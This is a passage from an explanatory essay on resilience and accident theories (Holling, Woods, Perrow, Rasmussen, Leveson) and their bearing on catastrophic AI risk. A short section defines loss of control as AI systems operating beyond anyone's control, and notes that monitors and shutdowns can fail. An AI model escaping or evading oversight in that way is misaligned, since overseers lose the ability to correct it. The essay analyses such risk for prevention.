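# Resilience research and what it offers for reducing catastrophic AI risk

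## What does resilience mean, and who studies it?

Resilience is a system's capacity to keep working, recover or adapt when something disturbs it, even something nobody planned for. Ecologists, disaster researchers, safety engineers and the people who run large websites all study it, in systems as different as fisheries, hospitals, power grids and air traffic control. Governments have also taken up the word. IRGC (2018), a risk-governance institute in Lausanne, wrote that the word had "exploded in usage" and listed the United States, the European Union, the United Nations and China among the places where it now affects policy.

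Advanced AI may fail in ways its developers did not foresee, so resilience research, which studies unforeseen failure, is a natural place to look for help. But its schools define resilience differently, and a definition that suits a forest may lead to poor advice for a company or a ministry.

### A hospital loses power

Suppose a storm cuts a hospital's mains power at night. A diesel generator in the basement starts and keeps the wards lit. Six hours later, floodwater reaches the fuel pump and the generator stops. The staff have batteries and torches, and a dozen patients cannot breathe without a machine.

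An engineer would describe the generator's *reliability*, which is the probability that a part or system does its specified job for a given time under given conditions. For example, a testing programme can check the claim that the generator starts and runs for three days in 99 tests out of 100. But the result applies only to the conditions tested. If the tests took place in a dry basement, we can't use the 99% figure to predict how the generator would perform in a wet one.

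*Robustness* is the ability to withstand a known, specified range of disturbances. A hospital with three days of fuel is robust to power cuts of up to three days. It can also be robust with mediocre equipment. If two generators each fail one time in 100, and their failures are independent, both fail only one time in 10,000. The failures are not independent if both generators are in the same basement, where one flood can disable them.

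*Safety* is freedom from unacceptable harm. A system can be reliable without being safe, as when a generator runs perfectly but its exhaust seeps into a ward. It can also stay safe after it stops working, as when a hospital loses power after moving every vulnerable patient elsewhere.

*Risk management* means deciding what to protect against. In its simplest quantitative form, an analyst lists the possible events, multiplies the probability of each by the loss it would cause, adds up the results and looks for measures that reduce the total at a reasonable cost. The hospital got its generator this way. Nobody had listed a flooded fuel pump, so it added nothing to the total and the analysis could not justify spending money to protect against it.

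*Resilience* shows in what the staff do next, none of which is in the emergency plan. Nurses squeeze air into patients' lungs by hand, a manager persuades a neighbouring hospital to take the worst cases, and a technician rigs up a pump from the laundry. These responses still depend on what the hospital had before the storm: enough people on the night shift, permission to act without waiting for a signature, and a phone number for the other hospital. David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, argues in *Resilience is a Verb* (2018) that adaptive capacity has to exist before the disruption that requires it.

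How the night went depended on both the generator and the nurses. A hospital is a *socio-technical system*, in which people, organisations, rules and machines jointly produce the outcome. Patriarca (2021) counts aircraft, ships and trains as further examples.

In *Aligning Different Schools of Thought on Resilience of Complex Systems and Networks* (2016), Yu, Rao and colleagues treat robustness and resilience as complements. They favour risk analysis and robust design when the system has clear borders, the time scale is hours or days, and the hazards are predictable. Over decades, when hazards are hard to predict, they favour what ecologists call *general resilience*, the capacity to deal with disturbances of every kind. They also warn against relying on robustness alone, because features that protect a feedback system against some disturbances necessarily expose it to others.

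### Forests, fisheries and the two senses of resilience

Much of the modern research goes back to the ecologist C. S. Holling's *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973), which distinguished two properties that his colleagues had tended to conflate. Holling defined *stability* as a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. A system is more stable if it returns faster and fluctuates less. He defined *resilience* as the ability to absorb change while keeping the same relationships among the system's parts. An ecosystem is resilient in this sense if its populations persist.

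Holling reasoned from a graph with the number of predators on one axis and the number of their prey on the other, so that a single point represents both populations and moves as they change. From some starting points, the populations spiral back towards their usual balance. Holling called the region containing these points a *domain of attraction*. If the populations start outside it, one species may die out. An analyst who looks only near the equilibrium will never find the boundary of this region.

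Holling's best-known case is the spruce budworm, an insect that feeds on the fir forests of eastern Canada. It had broken out six times since the early 1700s and was rare in between. An outbreak needs a forest full of mature fir and a run of unusually dry years, in which the budworm multiplies beyond the control of its predators and parasites. It destroys the mature fir but does less damage to the spruce and birch, which the fir had been crowding out. Then young fir grows back. The populations swing enormously, so stability is low, yet the trees, the insect and its enemies have all persisted, and Holling thought the swings were the reason. In the Great Lakes, by contrast, catches of sturgeon, herring and whitefish stayed high for a long time and then collapsed, and the stocks did not return to their old levels when fishing eased off.

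More than twenty years later, Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, called both properties resilience but distinguished two kinds. *Engineering resilience* concerns a system with one equilibrium, and its measures are resistance to disturbance and speed of return. *Ecological resilience* concerns a system with several possible regimes, and its measure is the size of the disturbance the system can absorb before it shifts to another regime. For a ball in a bowl, speed of return is how quickly the ball rolls back to the bottom after a push, while ecological resilience is how hard a push it takes to send the ball over the rim and into the next bowl. These can vary independently, since two bowls that return the ball equally fast can have rims of very different heights.

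The distinction matters because good results on one measure can hide a decline on the other. Holling's example is the semi-arid grassland of east and south Africa. Wild herds grazed it in intense bursts with long pauses between, which kept a balance between deep-rooted grasses that survive drought and more productive grasses that do not. Ranchers replaced the bursts with steady, moderate grazing by cattle. The productive grasses took over and the land yielded more, until a drought came that the old mixture would have survived but the new one could not. Woody shrubs then replaced the grass. *Ecological resilience* (2016), a short official definition from the US Geological Survey, adds that such a shift is often obvious once it has happened but very hard to predict.

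From cases like these, Holling concluded that reducing the variability of a living system "inevitably leads to loss of resilience" in the part being regulated. To check this, he collected figures on the range of internal temperatures that animals can survive. The range was about 40 degrees Celsius for cold-blooded animals on land, 30 for those in water, and 20 for birds and mammals, which keep their temperature nearly constant. Three groups of animals are weak evidence for the word "inevitably". Holling also noted that birds and mammals have done extremely well, which shows that a tightly controlled system can do well even if it tolerates a narrower range of conditions.

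Ecological resilience is also not always desirable. Crop pests are so hard to wipe out because they are highly resilient, and a regime that resists change can be bad for the people who live in it.

### Disasters, accidents and websites

The idea soon spread to infrastructure. In their book *Brittle Power*, Amory and L. Hunter Lovins called for a "design science of resilience" and acknowledged Holling's influence, as Lindseth recounts in *The Pre-History of Resilience in Ecological Research*. Disaster researchers also use the term for how towns, households and emergency services cope with events such as floods and earthquakes.

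*Resilience engineering*, the school that matters most for technology, has different roots. Woltjer, in *An overview of agility and resilience from crisis management to aviation*, traces it to safety science, human factors (the study of how people work with equipment) and cognitive systems engineering, which studies people and machines as a joint unit that perceives and decides. Woods edited the founding book of resilience engineering, *Resilience Engineering: Concepts and Precepts* (2006), with the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel and the safety engineer Nancy Leveson.

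EUROCONTROL's *A White Paper on Resilience Engineering for ATM* (2009), written for European air traffic management, sets out the reasoning. No procedure covers every situation, so people constantly adjust what they do to the time and resources they have. These adjustments usually make the work succeed. Occasionally, several of them combine unexpectedly and cause an accident even though no part has broken. If an operation fails once in 10,000 attempts, an investigator who studies only failures ignores the other 9,999, in which the same people made the same sort of adjustments and succeeded.

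EUROCONTROL also distinguishes *tractable* systems, which an analyst can describe completely, from *intractable* ones, which have many details, work in ways that are only partly understood, and change before anyone can finish describing them. Most established safety methods assume that systems are tractable. The white paper proposed resilience engineering for intractable systems, but it described the use of resilience engineering in air traffic management as still at the feasibility stage and recommended using the new methods alongside the existing ones.

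The founders of resilience engineering have since disagreed about how new the field is. Hollnagel calls the study of what goes right "Safety-II" and contrasts it with a traditional "Safety-I". Leveson (2020) replies in *Safety III* that his Safety-I has little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. Other safety researchers have asked whether the same ideas were already covered by "high reliability organisation", an older term for organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents. An appeal to "resilience engineering" therefore establishes little unless the reader knows whose version is meant.

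Software engineers joined the field around 2010. In *Resilience Engineering*, an April 2011 post on the blog Kitchen Soap, the web engineer John Allspaw urged people who run websites to read Hollnagel, Woods and the physician Richard Cook, whose work came out of aviation, space flight, health care and manufacturing. Allspaw already preferred to shorten the time it takes to repair a failure before trying to lengthen the time between failures, and he found some support for this in their work. A service that runs for 1,000 hours between failures and takes 10 hours to repair is up 99% of the time. A service that runs for 100 hours and takes one hour to repair is up just as much, but its team gets ten times as much practice at repair.

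Woods came to regard web operations as a natural laboratory because outages and near-outages are common even at the best companies. But as Allspaw himself acknowledged, accidents in his field don't kill people. This limits what the field can teach about resilience, since fast repair is an excellent strategy only when the damage can be repaired.

### Four concepts and what each would buy

By 2015 the term had so many uses that Woods (2015), in *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience engineering*, sorted them into four groups. *Rebound* means recovering from a shock and returning to the earlier state. *Robustness* means the same as it did in the example of the hospital's fuel tank. *Graceful extensibility* is Woods's own term for a system's ability to stretch at its limits instead of collapsing. Its opposite is *brittleness*, a sudden collapse when events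 push a system past the limits it was built for. *Sustained adaptability* is the ability to keep adapting to new surprises as conditions change over the years, which Woods attributes to the network's architecture, meaning how its units connect.

In *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts*, Dan Eisenberg, an operations researcher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, matches each concept to a purchase for a power grid: composite power poles for robustness, mobile repair crews for rebound, backup generators for extensibility, and microgrids (small local networks that can support new functions) for adaptability. Backup generators are closer to robustness, though, because people buy them with a particular event in mind, the power cut. Emergency departments are a better example of extensibility, and Woods (2016) uses them in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*.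 After a mass-casualty event, a department brings in new resources, relationships and priorities, and works in a way it never does on an ordinary day.

For the flooded hospital, the four concepts lead to four different bills:

| Concept | Example | What the hospital would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Rebound | Crews that quickly repair a damaged grid | A contract for emergency repairs within hours |
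| Robustness | Composite poles that survive storms | A flood wall, a larger fuel tank |
| Graceful extensibility | An emergency department that reorganises after a mass-casualty event | Spare staff, and authority for them to depart from the plan |
| Sustained adaptability | Microgrids that support new functions | Regular review of surprises, and the freedom to rearrange how departments and neighbouring hospitals share work |

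These purchases compete for one budget, and some conflict. Composite poles are sturdier than wooden ones, but Eisenberg points out that they cost more and make recovery harder when they fail. A hospital that prioritizes rebound would get its old generator running again quickly in the same basement, while one that prioritizes adaptability would reconsider keeping it there.

Spare night staff are the easiest item to cut, because they correspond to no event on the risk list. Woods thinks cuts like this happen all the time. In his account, people quietly fill the gaps in a system, so their managers conclude that it has no gaps. Under pressure to produce more, the managers then remove the slack that let people fill those gaps. Better measurement might protect the slack, but Yu and colleagues report that a system's performance is far easier to monitor than its capacity to adapt.

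### Respond, monitor, learn, anticipate

Hollnagel defines resilience by what an organisation does, and his definition has widened over time, as he recounts in *Resilience Engineering*, an essay on his website. In 2006 it was the ability to maintain or regain a dynamically stable state after a major mishap or under continuous stress. By 2010 it was the ability to adjust before, during or after changes and disturbances, and so to sustain required operations "under both expected and unexpected conditions". He has since extended it to cover opportunities as well as disturbances. The wider the definition becomes, the harder it is to say how a resilient organisation differs from one that is simply well run.

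His division of resilient performance into four abilities is more useful in practice. An organisation must be able to *respond* to what happens, *monitor* what could soon become a problem, *learn* the right lessons from the past, and *anticipate* threats and opportunities further off. The hospital responds by moving patients and monitors with a water gauge in the basement. It learns by finding out afterwards why nobody had thought of the pump, and anticipates by asking what heavier storms will do to the building in ten years.

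The abilities depend on one another. An organisation that only monitors and responds can survive for a while, but everything takes it by surprise, and it fails when a new event arrives before it has dealt with the last. Learning lets it correct what it watches for and how it reacts. Anticipation lets it act early, when action is easier, at the risk of preparing for something that never happens. Hollnagel puts one further skill above these, that of anticipating how the rest of the world will react to the organisation's own changes. For example, if a hospital becomes known for taking in its neighbours' patients, the neighbours may let their own reserves run down.

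Woods also lists anticipation, learning and readiness to respond, but instead of Hollnagel's monitoring he has *synchronising*, which means keeping people in different roles and at different levels coordinated as events speed up. Without it, each group can pursue its own goal sensibly and still make everyone else's job harder.

### Kinds of catastrophic AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths, the breakdown of services a whole country needs, or a lasting loss of people's ability to govern themselves. Resilience research might be relevant to four kinds of this risk.

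*Misuse* means deliberately using AI to do harm, for example by having it help build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. An attacker, unlike a flood, looks for the parts of a system that are unguarded.

An *accident* happens when an AI system causes harm that neither its developers nor its users intended, through a fault, a misread instruction or an unexpected interaction with other systems. Accidents are the type of AI risk most similar to the hospital and air traffic cases that resilience engineers have worked on.

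*Loss of control* means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Rebound is of little use once that has happened, so the other three concepts would have to be applied beforehand.

*Slow erosion of institutions* is the gradual weakening of courts, elections, news media or professions as people hand over to AI the work and judgement that kept them capable. There may be no single event to respond to, and for years the erosion could look like the ranchers' grassland, with output rising while the deep-rooted grasses disappear.

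## Why do complex systems fail when most of their parts work?

After a large accident, investigators usually look for a part that broke or a person who made a mistake. They tend to find one, but replacing that part or person may do little to prevent the next accident. Since the 1980s, researchers have offered four competing explanations of what else goes wrong. Charles Perrow blamed the structure of the technology, while a group of researchers at Berkeley thought a well-run organisation could overcome it. Jens Rasmussen blamed everyday pressure to save money and effort. Nancy Leveson blames inadequate control over how the parts interact.

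### Three Mile Island

Perrow, a sociologist, had never given industrial accidents a thought until a US government commission asked him to help investigate one, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*. This was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, and it became the central case of his theory. It unfolded as follows:

1. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March, the main feedwater pumps stopped. They supplied the steam generators, which carried heat away from the reactor. The American Nuclear Society traced the fault to either a water purifier or the air supply to a valve.
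2. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as they should. But the core was still producing heat, and no backup feedwater arrived, because someone had left both backup lines closed, as NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) records.
3. Pressure in the reactor's cooling loop rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed again 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open.
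4. A light in the control room indicated that the valve's power had gone off, so the operators assumed that the valve had shut. The light was working correctly. It was simply connected to the power supply and not to the valve itself.
5. Cooling water escaped through the valve. Steam formed in the loop and pushed water up into the pressurizer, the tank below the valve. The operators fixated on the high water level there, as the Union of Concerned Scientists recount in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, and cut back the pumps that were refilling the loop.
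6. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, the reactor lost some 32,000 gallons of coolant, over a third of the system's capacity. Part of the core melted, though NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes the releases outside the plant as very small.

According to Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, the owner would have suffered little more than a minor inconvenience if the valve had closed, if the operators had noticed it was open, or if they had left the pumps on.

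### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow attributed accidents like this to two properties of the system. *Interactive complexity* means that parts affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators can't readily see. At Three Mile Island, for example, a leak made one tank look too full. *Tight coupling* means that there is so little slack or time between parts that trouble in one reaches the next before anyone can act. Complexity kept the operators from understanding what was happening, and because of tight coupling, the core was damaged before they worked it out.

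Perrow thought that a system with both properties was bound to have such an accident eventually. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare. The two properties form a grid, which Perrow illustrated with examples like these:

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple, predictable interactions** | A vocational school | A dam |
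| **Complex interactions** | A university | A nuclear power plant |

A university has many unexpected interactions, but it also has slack. Another teacher can stand in for an absent one, and a dean can delay or retract a bad decision. A dam is easy to understand, but once one component fails, nobody can stop the failure from spreading to others. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary for people who work on patient safety, groups hospitals with nuclear plants as systems that have both unexpected interactions and little slack.

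Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled create a dilemma for managers. As a *Book Review* of Perrow's work explains, operators need freedom to act independently because nobody can predict how the parts will interact. But tight coupling means that one operator's actions immediately affect everyone else's work, so the system also needs central control. An organisation can't fully have both. Adding safeguards may not help, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped bring about the meltdown.

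### How far can anyone test this?

Perrow's grid is hard to test against accident records because, as he admitted in a footnote, he may have used those records to place some systems on it. If air traffic control has few accidents, for example, an analyst may assume that it "must" not be very complex or tightly coupled, then look for evidence of that. A grid drawn this way will match the accident record whether or not the theory is true.

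Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, add that Perrow's grid often doesn't match the accident record. Perrow put nuclear weapons and aircraft in the dangerous corner, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in over 60 years, and commercial aircraft have very few accidents. He put manufacturing in the safest corner, though oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. Leveson and colleagues also object to his rating whole industries, since engineers can choose how tightly to couple a design. For example, Perrow counted space missions as tightly coupled, but spacecraft designs are conservative and loosely coupled.

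This criticism is strong but not quite fair. Perrow's theory concerns accidents in which several failures interact unexpectedly, and he never claimed that most accidents were of this kind. If a refinery had a terrible record because of corroded pipes and careless maintenance, that would be little evidence for or against his theory. But this defence makes the theory harder to test, because someone has to decide after each accident whether it was the kind the theory covers. The word "inevitable" also makes testing harder, because without a predicted rate the theory is compatible with both thirty years without an accident and an accident tomorrow.

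A fair test would rate individual designs for complexity and coupling before looking at their accidents, then compare designs with similar hazards. Comparing a chemical plant with a bakery would be unfair, even though both transform materials, because only the chemical plant can poison a town.

### Organisations that rarely fail

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at Berkeley challenged Perrow most directly, by studying organisations that did dangerous work under conditions that seemed to fit his description, yet rarely had serious accidents. They observed two US aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and electricity utilities, including a nuclear plant. They called these *high-reliability organisations* and tried to identify what they had in common.

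Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who study how organisations work, later condensed the findings into five practices:

- **Preoccupation with failure:** people treat small errors as possible signs of a larger problem.
- **Reluctance to simplify:** they resist the first convenient explanation.
- **Sensitivity to operations:** they keep track of what is actually happening on the front line.
- **Commitment to resilience:** they practise catching errors and limiting the damage.
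- **Deference to expertise:** in a crisis, the person who knows most decides, whatever their rank.

At Three Mile Island, a crew with these habits might have asked what else could make the water level rise. But it is hard to know whether the habits caused the good records. The researchers picked organisations because they were safe, so they couldn't tell whether unsafe organisations had the same habits. Leveson and colleagues also argue that the chosen organisations had unusual advantages. Air traffic control, for instance, is deliberately loosely coupled. Controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart that they can correct a mistake before it causes an accident.

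The carriers were also easier to run safely than they looked. The studies took place in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather without much consequence. In war, the captain might have to launch anyway. La Porte himself described organisations that had nearly complete technical knowledge of what they were doing and whose technology changed slowly. Carrier landings had seen only a few major changes in about 75 years, and most companies don't have that long to learn how to run a technology safely.

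### Sagan and the bombs that did not go off

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents involving US nuclear weapons. The weapons seemed to support the optimists, because the military could enforce discipline, train constantly and pay for backups, and it had never had an accidental nuclear explosion.

Sagan nevertheless found a long series of *near misses*, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. In January 1968, for example, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. Part of its job was to watch the early-warning radar there as a backup, so that commanders could tell a Soviet attack from a broken radar. This backup created a new way to start a war by mistake. If a bomb had produced a nuclear explosion and destroyed the base, commanders would have lost the radar and the aircraft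 at once, which is what an attack would have looked like.

Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow better. But as Leveson and colleagues point out, the near misses he described can be read as proof of either luck or a robust system. The crash at Thule set off the bombs' conventional explosives, but the weapons' design prevented a nuclear explosion. To choose between the readings, we would need to know how many safeguards were left in each case and how likely they were to hold, which a list of near misses doesn't show. The list does undermine the idea that a clean record alone shows an organisation has its risks under control.

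### Drift towards the boundary

The arguments so far treat a system's level of danger as fairly fixed. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) was more interested in how a safe system becomes unsafe. He had spent decades studying industrial risk at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark.

He pictured everyday work as a point moving in a space with three edges. Beyond one edge, the organisation runs out of money. Beyond another, the staff can't cope with the workload. The third is the boundary of acceptable performance, and crossing it may cause an accident. Managers push work away from the financial edge, and workers move it away from the workload edge by looking for easier ways to do their jobs. People also constantly try small variations, which shift the point at random. Together, these tend to move the point towards the third edge.

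Several layers of safeguards can make this worse. If a job has four safeguards and a busy worker skips one, the other three still prevent an accident, so the shortcut seems harmless and becomes normal. Someone in another department may then skip a different safeguard for equally sensible reasons, without knowing about the first shortcut. Rasmussen argued that layered safeguards are likely to decay systematically when cost pressure dominates.

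Rasmussen's main example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. A crew member had failed to close the doors. But extra equipment had already made the ship less stable, truck and passenger loads were higher than expected, and managers were pressing for faster turnarounds. The company had also moved the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth required a different docking procedure. Different people made these decisions at different times, and nobody saw their combined effect. Rasmussen thought that if one "root cause" had been removed in a case like this, another would probably have triggered the accident later.

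He was equally sceptical of explanations that blame broken rules. Workers almost never follow every instruction exactly, which is why civil servants can strike by following them all. An investigator can therefore nearly always find a violation after an accident, but people may have been committing the same violation safely for years.

Rasmussen's remedy was to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it. Wider safety margins were less promising, because people tend to adapt and use them up. Safety campaigns can counter cost pressure, but only while they continue.

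His evidence comes from court reports on disasters such as Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, so it can't show how often organisations drift and then correct themselves. The high-reliability studies have the opposite weakness. His theory is easier to test in advance than Perrow's, though, because inspectors could check safeguards repeatedly at many sites and see whether they decay faster where cost pressure is greater.

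### Accidents as failures of control

Leveson proposed a further explanation in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*. In her model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), safety means keeping a system's behaviour within limits, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor or a minimum distance between aircraft. An accident happens when the controls fail to enforce these limits, whether or not any part has broken.

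The basic unit of STAMP is a control loop. For example, an operator might have to keep the pressure in a tank below a limit. The operator is the *controller*, and their beliefs about the tank's current state are the *process model*. If the operator believes the pressure is too high, they take a *control action*, such as opening a valve. Sensors measure what happens next, and this *feedback* updates the operator's beliefs. A computer can also be the controller, with its process model stored as software variables.

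The loop can go wrong at any point. At Three Mile Island, the light gave misleading feedback, so the operators wrongly believed the valve was closed. Cutting back the pumps was reasonable given what they believed about the plant.

NASA's Mars Polar Lander was lost in 1999 even though no component broke. The spacecraft slowed its descent with engines that had to switch off when it landed. Software controlled the engines and used signals from the landing legs to detect touchdown. The legs also produced a brief false signal when they unfolded in the air, which was expected. According to the investigators, the software treated this signal as a landing and switched off the engines, and the craft fell to the surface. The legs and the software both met their specifications, but the designers had failed to consider how the two would interact.

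STAMP applies the same loop to managers and regulators. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, uses it to explain a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene. Everyone believed that this liquid couldn't react with the catalyst pellets inside. Tests had once shown this, but the pellets' composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests.

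The liquid did react and produced gas. An automatic system then closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, where the plant burned off waste gas. The system worked as designed, but it also trapped the gas. The operators expected alarms and pressure swings during a restart, and their displays didn't show how fast the temperature was rising. They thought the reactor was warming too slowly, so they added heat until it exploded. Shell had seen similar incidents at other plants but hadn't acted on them at Moerdijk, and government inspectors had mostly checked that the right documents existed.

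This is a more useful account than "operators ignored alarms", because each broken loop suggests something to fix. But an investigator who knows how an accident ended can almost always find a control that would have prevented it, so explaining past accidents is weak evidence for STAMP. A harder test is whether engineers who use STPA, the hazard analysis built on STAMP, find dangers that other methods miss before an accident happens. Leveson writes that scientific comparisons are only beginning.

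### Redundancy, training and slack

The four explanations lead to different advice about three common safety measures:

| | Redundancy | Training | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Perrow** | Adds interactions and can cause accidents | Can't prepare people for interactions nobody foresaw | Helps by loosening the coupling |
| **High-reliability researchers** | Spare equipment and extra people catch errors | Essential, along with authority for front-line staff | Gives people time to notice and correct errors |
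| **Rasmussen** | Can hide the decay of other safeguards | Should include practice near the boundary | Tends to disappear under cost pressure |
| **Leveson** | Helps against random breakdowns, not design errors | Helps if people also know the state of the wider system | Something engineers can design in, at a cost |

Leveson and colleagues think that Perrow and his critics were talking about different systems when they disagreed about redundancy. On an aircraft carrier, at least three people share control over setting the gear that stops landing aircraft. If one makes a random slip, another can catch it. But a backup with the same design flaw can fail for the same reason. The space shuttle *Challenger* had two rubber seals in each of its booster joints, and in 1986 the failure of the first led to the failure of the second. Having a backup had also made managers more willing to launch in cold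 weather. This is why a *common-cause failure*, in which several supposedly separate safeguards fail for one shared reason, is dangerous. Leveson and colleagues would rather remove the hazard, for example by replacing a toxic material with a harmless one.

They resolve the dispute about front-line authority in a similar way. Permission to stop is most valuable when there is a safe way to stop. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can abort a landing, which works because the aircraft usually has plenty of empty sky to return to. A pilot who aborts a landing at a busy airport may fly into the path of another aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Pilots still need the authority to abort, but someone has to arrange the runways and traffic so that aborting is safe.

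This reading of the dispute seems only partly right to me. Loose coupling makes most of the advice work better, but it also costs money. Wide spacing between aircraft limits how many can fly, and the cost pressure Rasmussen described will always give someone a reason to narrow it.

### Do AI systems meet Perrow's conditions?

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argued early on that AI systems are susceptible to normal accidents. Machine-learning systems are complex and opaque, so operators often can't tell whether an error came from a sensor, the training data or an attacker. Many are also tightly coupled. For example, trading algorithms and cyber-defence systems can act on one another faster than a human supervisor can intervene. Maas thought some AI systems might be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear plants.

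He also thought companies had reasons to keep quiet about errors, such as deadlines and trade secrets, and that competition rewarded whoever moved fastest. Near misses, he added, might be hard to recognise in an opaque system, so developers might get few warnings they could learn from. Like Perrow, he thought monitors and automatic shutdowns could add failures of their own, partly because people take more risks when they trust a safeguard. He suggested slowing systems down outside their intended settings, using a variety of AI designs and sharing incident reports, but called these ideas largely speculative.

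Maas allowed for exceptions. A court that takes sentencing advice from an algorithm acts slowly enough for someone to check the advice. In fields such as health care and transport, everyone involved also has an interest in safety and a reason to share lessons. The same AI model can be loosely coupled in one place and tightly coupled in another. If it drafts letters for a clerk, there is time to catch mistakes, but there may not be if it is connected directly to a payment system. Leveson's objection to rating whole industries therefore also applies to rating "AI" as a whole, and Maas's argument works best for particular deployments.

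Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make a more basic objection in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They argue that famous disasters mostly came from dangers people already knew about, which organisations failed to act on because of their incentives, culture and politics, rather than from unforeseeable interactions. Three Mile Island gives them some support. In 1977, the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut off cooling water too early, but the warning never reached the crew in Pennsylvania. Defenders of Perrow can reply that large organisations receive many warnings, and the important one is much easier to pick out afterwards.

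If Kroll and colleagues are right, AI developers should worry less about inevitable surprises and more about whether staff can report bad news and get a response. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) also draws on the engineering tradition that Leveson works in, taking from it seven lessons for preventing harm from AI. The high-reliability model is harder to apply to AI because the organisations that inspired it had nearly complete technical knowledge and slow-changing technology, and AI developers have neither.

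Slow systems can do harm as well. Kroll and colleagues describe an algorithm that helped decide which US patients received extra care. It used the cost of past treatment as a stand-in for how ill people were. Less money is spent on Black patients with the same conditions, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. The developers had time to catch the error and were worried about bias, but they didn't see that their choice of measure had introduced it.

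Several findings would count against Maas. AI incidents might prove just as common and severe in slow, loosely coupled deployments as in fast, tightly coupled ones. Investigators might keep tracing incidents to a single fault that someone had already reported. Or researchers might come to understand the inside of AI models well enough that opacity stops being a problem. To learn from the incident record, researchers would have to rate each deployment's complexity and coupling before knowing which ones had failed. Otherwise they would repeat the circular reasoning Perrow admitted to in his footnote.

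## What lets people and machines cope with an event nobody planned for?

Perrow, Rasmussen and Leveson mostly tried to explain how systems get into trouble. David Woods wanted to explain why some systems keep coping with trouble nobody foresaw, while others cope for years and then collapse. *Plus c’est la même chose, plus ça change* (2021), a post on the resilience engineering blog Surfing Complexity, explains that both kinds of system adapt at first. The difference appears when their surroundings change again. Woods published his answer in 2018 as the theory of graceful extensibility, a system's ability to stretch instead of collapsing.

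The theory starts by assuming that resources are always finite and that change never stops. People accept both assumptions but often design systems as if they were false. *There is no escape from the adaptive universe* (2020), an earlier post on the same blog, Surfing Complexity, describes how this happens in software. After a difficult project, a team promises to build the next system properly. But the next project is also short of time and staff, so the team takes shortcuts again, and then a change makes the design's assumptions wrong.

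Woods earlier listed surprise as a separate item, but the post argues that surprise follows from the other two. An organisation with finite resources can prepare for only some events, and continuing change will eventually produce events it has not prepared for.

### Running out of capacity

Woods describes a system as a network of *units*, such as a nurse, a ward, a whole hospital or a piece of software. Each unit has a limited range of responses, which he calls its *capacity for manoeuvre*, and every demand uses some of it. A unit reaches *saturation* when it has no capacity left to respond to further demands. Woods judges the risk of saturation by comparing a unit's remaining capacity with what current and upcoming demands will require.

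This comparison doesn't depend on a complete list of possible events. If every nurse on a ward is busy, the ward is in danger whether the next problem is a flood, a fire or a patient with a rare disease.

Woods derives ten "proto-theorems" from the two assumptions and acknowledges that they need more testing. They amount to three broad claims. First, every unit has limits and events beyond those limits will occur, so every unit needs some way to extend its capacity as saturation approaches. Second, no unit can always extend itself far enough alone, so its neighbours in the network have to lend it capacity, and their actions can leave a struggling unit with more room or less. Third, no design removes certain constraints. Every unit sees the situation from one position, no position shows everything, and units routinely misjudge how much they can handle.

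### When should a fire commander call for help?

Suppose a fire commander arrives at a burning block of flats with four crews. Three start work and one waits. The fire spreads to another flat every eight minutes, and each new flat needs one more crew. Help from a neighbouring station takes 12 minutes to arrive.

If the commander waits until all her crews are busy, she calls for help at minute 8. Another flat catches fire at minute 16, and help arrives at minute 20. For four minutes nobody fights the fire in that flat, and by then one crew may not be enough. To have help in time, she must call by minute 4, while one of her crews is still idle. She needs to judge whether her remaining capacity will last until more arrives, and knowing that a crew is idle does little to help her judge that.

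At minute 4, she doesn't know that the fire will keep spreading. Suppose that running short of crews is 50 times as bad as making an unnecessary call. Calling early is then worthwhile if the chance of running short is above one in 50, or 2%. A commander who follows this rule may make dozens of unnecessary calls for each one that matters. If her superiors count only the unnecessary calls, they will think she is wasteful and press her to wait longer.

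The neighbouring station also takes a risk, because its own district has less cover while its crews are away. It is more likely to lend them if it expects the same help in return. A third station might send a crew to cover that district, but somebody has to notice the need first. This is why Woods treats the network as part of each unit's capacity. Four crews with helpful neighbours may handle a larger fire than six crews without such neighbours.

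### How efficiency uses up the reserve

Woods distinguishes a unit's *base* capacity, which it uses far from its limits, from its *extended* capacity, which it uses near them. He argues that a unit needs both and that improving one can reduce the other.
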